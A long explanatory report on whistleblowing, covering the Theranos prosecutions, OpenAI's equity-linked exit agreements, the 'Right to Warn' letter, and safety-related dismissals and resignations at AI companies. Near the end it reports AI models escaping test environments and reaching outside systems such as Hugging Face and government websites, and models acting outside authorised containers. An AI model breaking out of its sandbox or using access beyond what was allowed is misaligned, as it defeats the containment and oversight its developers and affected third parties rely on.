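The criminal investigators could search far more records than CMS had. George Scavdis, an FDA agent, worked through a government database of more than six million documents, matching test results with complaint logs and doctors' emails. He identified more than 70 doctors and patients to interview, according to El-Hinnawy and Peabody in *Patient Advocacy Lies at Heart of FDA Agent's Theranos Case*. Theranos had wrongly told one woman that her ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can be fatal, had dissolved. Cheung and Shultz could never have found her because they knew only the samples and not the patients they came from.

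Holmes's trial began in August 2021 and lasted 46 court days, with 32 witnesses. Cheung testified about the failed quality checks, and Rosendorff testified about his warnings to Holmes and the pressure to vouch for results. Prosecutors listed Shultz as a possible witness but never called him. He told NPR he didn't know why, but guessed that his emails "just spoke for themselves".

Holmes's lawyers cross-examined Rosendorff for more than four days. By then he worked for PerkinElmer, another company that the same CMS inspectors were investigating, and the judge let the lawyers ask whether this gave him a reason to please the government. The judge stopped them from asking about two of his other jobs.

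Holmes, who had rejected the quality-control concerns that Cheung and Shultz raised in early 2014, then testified in her own defence. Under questioning, she conceded that the CMS report had vindicated those concerns.

The jury could use the CMS report only to decide what Holmes knew and intended. The judge told jurors that they couldn't convict her just because the laboratory had broken regulations.

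On appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided that parts of the testimony by Rosendorff, Pandori and Das were expert opinions, which the judge should have handled under stricter rules. It called any error harmless because all three were qualified and there was plenty of other evidence. It found no such problem with the testimony of Cheung, who had mostly described what she saw the machine display.

### The verdicts

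Holmes and Balwani faced the same twelve charges at separate trials. Holmes's jury reached its verdict in January 2022, and Balwani's did that July.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against three investors who bought shares in 2013 | No verdict | Guilty on all three counts |
| Fraud against three investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty on all three counts | Guilty on all three counts |
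| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against patients, four counts | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped one | Guilty on all four counts |

Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. He also made them jointly liable for repaying $452 million. The money is for investors, Safeway and Walgreens, not for patients.

The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in February 2025. It later refused to rehear Holmes's case (ABC7 News, *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*) and, in December, Balwani's. Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, arguing that the appeals court had applied the wrong standard to his claim that prosecutors left false testimony by investors uncorrected (Berg, 2026, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). The Supreme Court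 declined in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

In March 2026, Davila cut Holmes's sentence by a year, to ten and a quarter years, under a new guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Reason's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reproduces much of his decision. Davila did not count patients when he assessed hardship. The investors had all declared when they bought their shares that they could afford to lose the whole investment. He reasoned that hardship depends on the victim's wealth, so even a loss of more than $450 million did not rule out the reduction.

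Holmes has also asked President Trump to release her early, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026). She could move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026).

### Whether the verdicts vindicate a complaint about patient safety

Shultz celebrated Holmes's conviction but was disappointed that the jury had acquitted her of defrauding patients. According to Dark Daily, he said he had stuck his neck out "to protect those patients", not the $100 million Betsy DeVos had invested.

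To convict Holmes on the patient counts, the jurors had to be sure that she had deliberately set out to cheat patients of their money, so her acquittal doesn't mean they thought the tests were safe. She had met the investors and made false claims to them herself, whereas patients had mostly dealt with pharmacies, doctors and advertisements. Balwani ran the patient laboratory, and prosecutors had evidence linking him to inaccurate results and to buying advertising, which may explain why a different jury convicted him on every patient count.

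The CMS findings, the voided results and Holmes's own concession best confirm what Cheung and Shultz reported, and none of them required proof of what she intended. The convictions for investor fraud support their reports less directly, because Holmes had also lied about military contracts, revenue and endorsements from drug companies. The Ninth Circuit noted that prosecutors could prove those lies without showing that the Edison was unreliable.

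Balwani's conviction comes closer to confirming a complaint about patients, because a jury found that he had defrauded them. But the verdict is little evidence of how often the tests were wrong or how many people were harmed.

### How long it took

Rosendorff emailed Holmes in August 2013 that the device was not ready, and Shultz sent his complaint in April 2014. Counting from each of those emails gives the following delays:

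| Step | Date | Months after Rosendorff's email | Months after Shultz's email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Journal publishes its first article | October 2015 | 26 | 18 |
| CMS reports immediate jeopardy | January 2016 | 29 | 21 |
| Theranos voids all Edison results | March 2016 | 31 | 23 |
| CMS orders the sanctions | July 2016 | 35 | 27 |
| Theranos announces the laboratory closures | October 2016 | 38 | 30 |
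| The SEC charges Theranos, Holmes and Balwani | March 2018 | 55 | 47 |
| A jury convicts Holmes | January 2022 | 101 | 93 |
| A jury convicts Balwani | July 2022 | 107 | 99 |

CMS found immediate jeopardy only about four months after Cheung's letter. An earlier letter might have stopped the testing much sooner, although Shultz had written to New York in early 2014 with no visible result.

Theranos had already stopped using the Edison when the Journal published, so all the voided results had reached patients before the public learned of any problem. If Theranos produced those results at a steady rate from January 2014 to June 2015, more than 40,000 of them came after Shultz's email. The true number may well be higher, because the company tested fewer people in its first months.

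## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Theranos used lawyers and investigators to pressure former staff. A private company whose employees hold valuable shares can do this more cheaply, because it may still control their vested equity (the shares or options they have already earned). In May 2024, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity and staying free to criticise the company.

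### How a company controls equity that staff have already earned

The simplest way for a company to use an employee's equity against her is to cancel it. The contracts that come with equity in a private company can let the company take back her stake if it dismisses her or she refuses to sign something. Most employees don't expect this, any more than they expect an employer to reclaim last year's salary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

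A company can also let an employee keep her equity but exclude her from tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets current and former employees sell equity for cash. An employee with $2 million of shares who is excluded from every tender offer still owns $2 million on paper, so the company can truthfully say it has taken nothing from her. But she can't buy a house with it, and the shares may be worth much less by the time she can sell.

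### Whether stock options discourage reports

Equity might keep employees quiet even if nobody threatens it, because exposing a fraud usually lowers the share price. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) tested this in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, using companies accused of misstating their finances. According to Posner (2016), they analysed 784 shareholder class actions. They counted the options each company granted to ordinary staff during the misreporting, then compared the total with grants at control companies and with its own grants in other years.

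The accused companies gave ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies, according to the trade magazine CFO. Among the accused companies, those where nobody blew the whistle had granted an average of 2.44% of shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at those where an employee did. Grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped, Fortune (2017) reported.

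Call and colleagues concluded that managers had a reason to use options to discourage whistleblowing. The pattern is consistent with that but has other possible explanations. For example, a company with an inflated share price might grant more options because they look valuable to staff and cost it little cash. In a published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan called the findings intriguing but the evidence "largely circumstantial". The sample also leaves out any fraud that never led to a shareholder lawsuit because options had kept employees quiet.

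These employees could at least sell their shares on an exchange once their options vested. The staff at OpenAI needed the company's cooperation.

### What OpenAI's exit papers required

Piper (2024) revealed the exit agreement on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. It forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Five days later Vox published a second report with some of the documents. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, its form of equity.

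| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation letter | The employee must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | In return for her silence, the employee keeps equity she has already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
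| Incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, April 2023 | OpenAI may cancel the units of anyone who doesn't sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's units to zero, and choose who takes part in tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |

A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and many employers ask departing employees to sign one. Employers usually offer severance in return, but OpenAI offered vested equity that the employees thought they already owned.

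US contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange for the other's promise, so a court might have refused to enforce an employee's promise of silence for which OpenAI gave nothing new. OpenAI could have replied that the equity had always been conditional on a release. An employee who wanted a court to settle the question would have had to risk losing her equity.

She also had little time to get advice. The separation letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. Seven days usually include only the five business days that California requires employers to allow for consulting a lawyer, so the deadline was not necessarily unlawful, but it was very short for a lifelong promise that could affect millions of dollars. When one employee asked for another week, a representative said the company required a signature within seven days.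 When another asked for two more weeks, a representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who signed the exit agreements took on unlimited personal liability for harm they later caused to OpenAI's finances or reputation. The post dates the agreements to 2017 or earlier.

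One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity. Instead, it warned in new papers that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This was almost as serious, because he might have to wait years for a stock-market listing before he could sell his shares.

### Altman's and Kwon's explanations

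Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the exit papers and that he had not known about it. Kwon acknowledged in a message to employees that it had been there since 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

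The signatures make both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Altman's was the only name on the signature page of the 2023 incorporation documents, which referred several times to the company's power over equity. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, and the company didn't directly answer. Kwon said OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us".

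Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers wrote, and Altman may not have read this one closely. His signature proves that he approved the terms, but not that he knew how staff were using them. The employees who sent the emails, however, clearly knew about the condition and described it as a rule for everyone. If senior managers learned of the problem in April, they had several weeks to tell former staff before a reporter did.

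The former employees who spoke to Vox were worried that OpenAI could take back their equity. The claim that it never did so does not address that worry, though Vox did not report a case in which the company had cancelled anyone's units.

### The withdrawal

Within a week, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and release former employees from existing ones. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

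OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement clauses were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg described those released as a majority of past employees. Mutual promises are easier to defend, since both sides gain something. But the public couldn't tell how many mutual agreements there were, and someone still bound by a secret one might not have been free to say so.

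The other gap was in tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. The spokesperson didn't promise never to exclude anyone, or say how much each person could sell. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

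The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. The New York Times reported that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He expected to lose it. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's equity, so his refusal seems to have done him little harm beyond weeks of uncertainty.

Most of the former employees in Vox's account gave in, which was reasonable even for someone who suspected a bluff. Suppose an engineer with a $1.7 million stake would pay up to $50,000 to remain free to criticise the company. She should refuse to sign only if she thinks the chance of losing her equity is below about 3%, and the company has just told her in writing that she could lose it.

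The threat cost OpenAI almost nothing. FTX spent millions on its whistleblowers, whereas OpenAI could obtain a promise of silence by letting an employee keep her vested equity. The company had no reason to cancel the equity of anyone who signed, and it could quietly decide not to carry out the threat against anyone who refused. A record of never having cancelled equity therefore shows that OpenAI spared those who refused, but gives very little indication of how many others signed because of the threat.

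Secrecy kept employees from learning whether OpenAI would carry out the threat. A departing employee would have been much more willing to refuse to sign if she had known that earlier refusers still had their units. But people who had signed couldn't discuss the agreement, and those who hadn't had a reason to keep quiet while their equity was in doubt. Whistleblowers Blog noted that few employees were willing to talk publicly about OpenAI, partly because of the exit agreements. It's impossible to say how many of those who stayed quiet had a safety concern to report, and some probably had no complaint at all.

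Once free to speak, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Most whistleblower laws would not have protected this statement, because it was an opinion about the company's priorities rather than a report of a crime. A non-disparagement clause could have suppressed it even though he revealed no secret.

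### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that until governments oversaw these companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They said ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

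Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did all signed anonymously. Even after OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms, they apparently did not feel safe enough to put their names to a fairly moderate letter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

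The table compares the signatories' four requests with OpenAI's statements of May 2024 and the *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) published in January.

| What the signatories asked of AI companies | OpenAI's position |
| --- | --- |
| Don't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism through vested equity | Removed the clause from its standard exit papers and promised never to take vested equity |
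| Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Has an anonymous hotline, run by its compliance team, which may pass safety concerns to a board committee |
| Let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets | Lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but makes no similar promise about the public |
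| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Counts unauthorised disclosure, including leaks to the media, as misconduct |

The fourth request is the most controversial. An employee who decides that the internal process has failed might be wrong about the danger, and might publish details that help a competitor or someone who wants to misuse the technology. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should try a proper anonymous process first once one existed. OpenAI gives national security as a reason to keep its ban on revealing trade secrets, although it says the ban doesn't override legally protected disclosures.

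OpenAI started its hotline in April 2024, before the letter, but the signatories wanted a route that didn't depend on the company's own staff. Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team and subject experts review a safety concern, and they may conclude that the right managers have already made the decision. That would often be sensible, since people at an AI company can honestly disagree about what risk is acceptable. But it would not have reassured a laboratory worker at Theranos who objected to a decision made by the managers with the authority to make it.

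OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly, as any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, which would seem to include cancelling equity. But it covers employees, interns, agents and others who provide services to OpenAI, and protects former employees only where European Union law requires it. A former researcher in San Francisco who worries about her units therefore has to rely on the promises of May 2024 and on whatever her contract now provides.

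### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that staff had to give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, The Washington Post reported. If the allegations are true, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on hindering people who want to report to it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

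The complaint addressed a different part of the problem than the Vox reports did. The rule protects only reports to the SEC, so it could allow a lifelong ban on public criticism. But requiring employees to waive whistleblower awards could violate the rule, as in the Monolith case, even if OpenAI had never mentioned equity.

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who has long supported whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman in August 2024 to ask what OpenAI had done to change its agreements. In a separate letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, cited the non-disparagement clauses and argued that OpenAI appeared to be putting commercial success ahead of transparency and safety.

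No penalty or other outcome of the SEC complaint had become public by December 2026. The SEC can investigate for years without announcing anything, so the lack of news doesn't clear the company. A fine would probably have been small for a company that investors then valued at some $80 billion. At the rate in the Monolith case, about $10,200 per agreement, 500 unlawful agreements would have cost OpenAI about $5 million. The company had already changed its exit papers within days of the first news report, two months before the complaint.

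### Anthropic's agreements and current policies

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had also used non-disparagement agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish said on LessWrong in the summer of 2024 after another user alleged it there. He wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. It had been removing them since 1 June. He added that Anthropic would not enforce existing agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

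Someone who refuses a severance agreement usually gives up some weeks or months of extra pay, whereas employees leaving OpenAI thought they might lose most of their savings. Companies also have ordinary reasons for such a clause, since a dismissed employee may not fully know why she was dismissed.

Anthropic's agreements were more like OpenAI's in their secrecy. McCandlish first wrote that some had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. One signer replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. McCandlish then said that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

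Anthropic later promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. It made this commitment in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The company describes the governance commitments in the 2026 version as similar to the previous ones. Anthropic says staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously.

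Outsiders know less about exit agreements at other AI companies. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, once found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic then took similar steps, and OpenAI expanded its own policy in January 2026, The Information reported. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. But these policies cover reporting, not exit agreements, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI's agreements became public only because former employees gave them to a reporter.

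### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling, until about the middle of May 2027, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Once the waiting period ends, former employees won't normally need Anthropic to organise a sale, so the company will lose one means of pressure that private employers have, though current staff will still have unvested equity to lose.

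OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said it might wait, because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that it planned another tender offer for employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. Altman said in September that the company would not list that year. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was expected to list by early 2027. Someone shut out of OpenAI's tender offers in May 2024 would therefore still have had no public market for their shares in December 2026, more than two and a half years later.

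## Dismissals and resignations over safety at AI companies

OpenAI's exit terms applied to departing staff whatever their reason for leaving, but that reason is important in deciding whether an employer retaliated. A researcher who resigns to warn the public may give up a lot of money, but her employer hasn't punished her for the warning. A company can also ignore an employee's warning without firing her.

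### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. Elon Musk had founded it the year before, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. In June 2026 Kim sued xAI and its new owner, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for warning that Grok was biased and dangerous.

The details come from Kim's own lawyers, in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). By their account, he raised his concerns many times:

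- December 2024: Kim complains that xAI devotes too few resources to safety.
- January 2025: He warns that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons.
- June 2025: He starts a study of Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.
- July 2025: He proposes tougher tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Later that month he moves to the safety team full-time.
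- August 2025: He sends a written report on discrimination to the legal department. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, gets a copy.
- 12 September 2025: He updates Musk on the project.
- 15 September 2025: Ba fires him, in the week he and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders.

Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and called AI safety "useless". He also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. Ba is not a defendant. He left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, Financial Express reported.

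Kim says Ba took him to an interview room that Monday evening and told him the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba made Kim end the call and dismissed him. An HR representative took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Hendrycks told Kim later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing.

If this account is accurate, Kim has better evidence than most people in his position. His employer dismissed him three days after he spoke to Musk and has kept changing its explanation, which makes each version harder to believe. Hendrycks also witnessed part of the meeting, whereas Susan Fowler's manager threatened her in private. But Hendrycks is not neutral, because he worked on the project and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit.

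Kim's firing may have other explanations. Companies cancel projects and dismiss the people who run them. Not everyone at xAI opposed the bias study, which the head of one of its research teams had approved. Kim also says that Musk told him on 12 September that Ba couldn't name a single rubric the company used to evaluate its models. If Ba heard about that conversation, he may have fired Kim out of embarrassment, which isn't quite the same as punishing him for a safety warning. xAI could also argue that Kim was complaining about its priorities, while the California whistleblower law he relies on protects reports of suspected illegality.

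Kim alleges that xAI also wanted to stop his equity from vesting. His claim is weaker than Matthew Truebe's against Cerebral, which fired Truebe a day before a quarter of his options vested. Kim's complaint gives no amount or vesting date, and on the usual schedule he would have passed the one-year mark five months earlier.

Some of the evidence on whether Kim was right about Grok is public. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim blames clumsy instructions that the company added to counter what it saw as bias in the model. Either explanation suggests weak safeguards, but neither shows that Grok had the racial biases Kim was measuring. His lawyers also point to the sexual deepfakes, some of children, that Grok generated after he left. Those led to lawsuits and official investigations, but the warnings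 listed in the complaint were mostly about other dangers.

His written report should be easier to assess, because a tester can give Grok pairs of questions that differ only in the race of the person described and count how often the answers differ. xAI's legal department received the report, so the company can't easily claim, as Uber's HR department did with Fowler, that it has no record of a complaint.

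xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when bad publicity would hurt most. That may have strengthened his bargaining position, but it has no bearing on whether his account is true. By December 2026 there was no public ruling on the merits.

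Outsiders know much less about another accusation against xAI. A former senior finance employee said he left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity there. He made the claim in a demand for arbitration, which is private, and it became public only because OpenAI (2025) described it in a court filing. xAI was suing OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI had a motive to publicise it.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

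Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a startup that builds humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in November 2025, claiming that the company had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

His case is the closest to Theranos because he warned about something engineers can measure. He alleges that the company's main robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull, according to Kalil in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Anyone with the robot and a force sensor could check that claim. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

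A high reading wouldn't establish how dangerous the robot is, though. Many factory robots are strong enough to kill, and companies manage the risk by keeping people away from them, which is much harder in a home. Figure forecast that it would have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, so it matters what stops the robot from using its full strength near a person.

Gruendel also accuses the company of misleading investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel prepared a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors and warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a big funding round. This accusation doesn't depend on whether a robot ever hurts anyone. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their plans, but a court could compare what the investors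 saw with what Figure then did.

Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal to a "vague" change in business direction. After he sued, the company said that he had performed poorly and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Employers often give a polite reason at first and a harsher one when someone sues, so the change isn't proof of retaliation. Performance reviews from before his warnings would be much better evidence, because bad reviews would give Figure a strong defence, while good ones would leave it to explain what went wrong in a few days.

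### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. TechSpot reported that she had opposed "adult mode", a version of ChatGPT for mature conversations that Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that she had also raised concerns about child safety and that the company fired her within weeks of her objections.

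OpenAI told Beiermeister that she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal article that The Currency republished. She called the allegation that she had discriminated against anyone "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

The public evidence can't settle this. A company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously even when it is about someone who has criticised a product. Otherwise, any manager could protect herself from dismissal by raising a safety concern. But an accusation of misconduct is a convenient way to get rid of a critic, particularly since colleagues may be reluctant to defend her.

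Retaliation is less likely if the male colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to adult mode. It would also matter who investigated his complaint, whether they wanted the product to launch, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives. The records of all this belong to the company. Beiermeister had also been on leave before her dismissal, so the timing is harder to interpret than in Kim's case.

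Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger whistleblower law, present the dismissal as part of a pattern, but they concede that retaliation would be almost impossible to prove. If so, the case is weak evidence for a pattern. Their argument that the uncertainty affects everyone still at the company is more persuasive. An OpenAI employee who saw a critic of adult mode lose her job might decide to keep quiet about the next product, even if OpenAI had acted properly.

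### Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

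Leike posted this on the day Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreement. Anyone who had signed that agreement would have broken it by writing the same thing, even though Leike gave away no technical secrets or figures. Others could also have checked his remark about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so its records would show how much of this the team received.

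Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, after three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how high the stakes were. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

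Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity there would have started to vest. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left with none of it, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He lost the Anthropic equity because of when he chose to leave, and the company took nothing he had earned. The loss makes him more credible, since he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. His OpenAI equity probably does too, because he was criticising a company in which he still had a stake.

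The headline called the researcher who quit Anthropic a whistleblower, but he reported no specific misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. According to Gizmodo, he also acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed.

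An ordinary NDA would therefore have been little use against him, but a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's old one would have covered nearly everything he wrote. Anthropic had promised in 2024 that its own non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Anthropic had not issued an official response when The Next Web reported this.

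Hubinger and Marks used their names, which is striking because all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 did so anonymously. But both are senior, and Anthropic's leaders have also warned publicly about the dangers of AI. A junior employee who accused a particular manager of skipping a safety test would be taking a bigger risk, and the case would tell us more about how free staff are to speak out.

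Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that more than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. The timing probably helped the posts spread, because over the summer both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

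The posts alarmed some members of Congress who were away from Washington, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. It's hard to know how much of this was due to Coxon. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that his post, like earlier ones, had left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

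### The warnings about OpenAI's model testing

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers that the company's oversight of its model tests was weak, and that executives had disregarded the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarise the report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

OpenAI's conduct resembles the first stage at Theranos, when staff told managers about a problem and the managers carried on anyway. That conduct counts as retaliation only if OpenAI also punished the people who spoke up. Managers at any fast-growing company hear more warnings than they can act on, and some of those warnings are wrong.

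The employees' safety warnings look much better in hindsight. In one cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had also got into or probed other outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. These incidents vindicate the employees only to the extent that they gave their warnings beforehand and pointed to the same weaknesses.

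OpenAI was taking the problem seriously by the time the article appeared. On 25 September it paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. These were expensive decisions for a company competing with other developers. But they are evidence only of what its executives thought in late September, after the break-ins, not of how they had treated earlier warnings from staff.

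Test logs and the dates of internal messages could settle much of this, but outsiders struggle to get them. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic in August about its own incidents. In September he complained that the company had not released the logs he wanted or told him how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off part of a computer system where it was supposed to stay. Companies can have good reasons to withhold raw logs, which might show criminals how to attack someone else's systems. But a federal laboratory inspector would not have had to rely on a letter to get them.

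### How these cases compare with Theranos and Uber

| Case | What the employer did or allegedly did | Evidence | Who outside the company could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theranos: Cheung and Shultz | Threatened to sue them and hired investigators | Quality-control data, emails, the letter to Cheung | CMS, which could demand records and close the laboratory |
| Uber: Fowler | Blocked transfers, lowered her score and threatened to dismiss her | Screenshots and emails that she kept | The EEOC, which investigated the wider culture |
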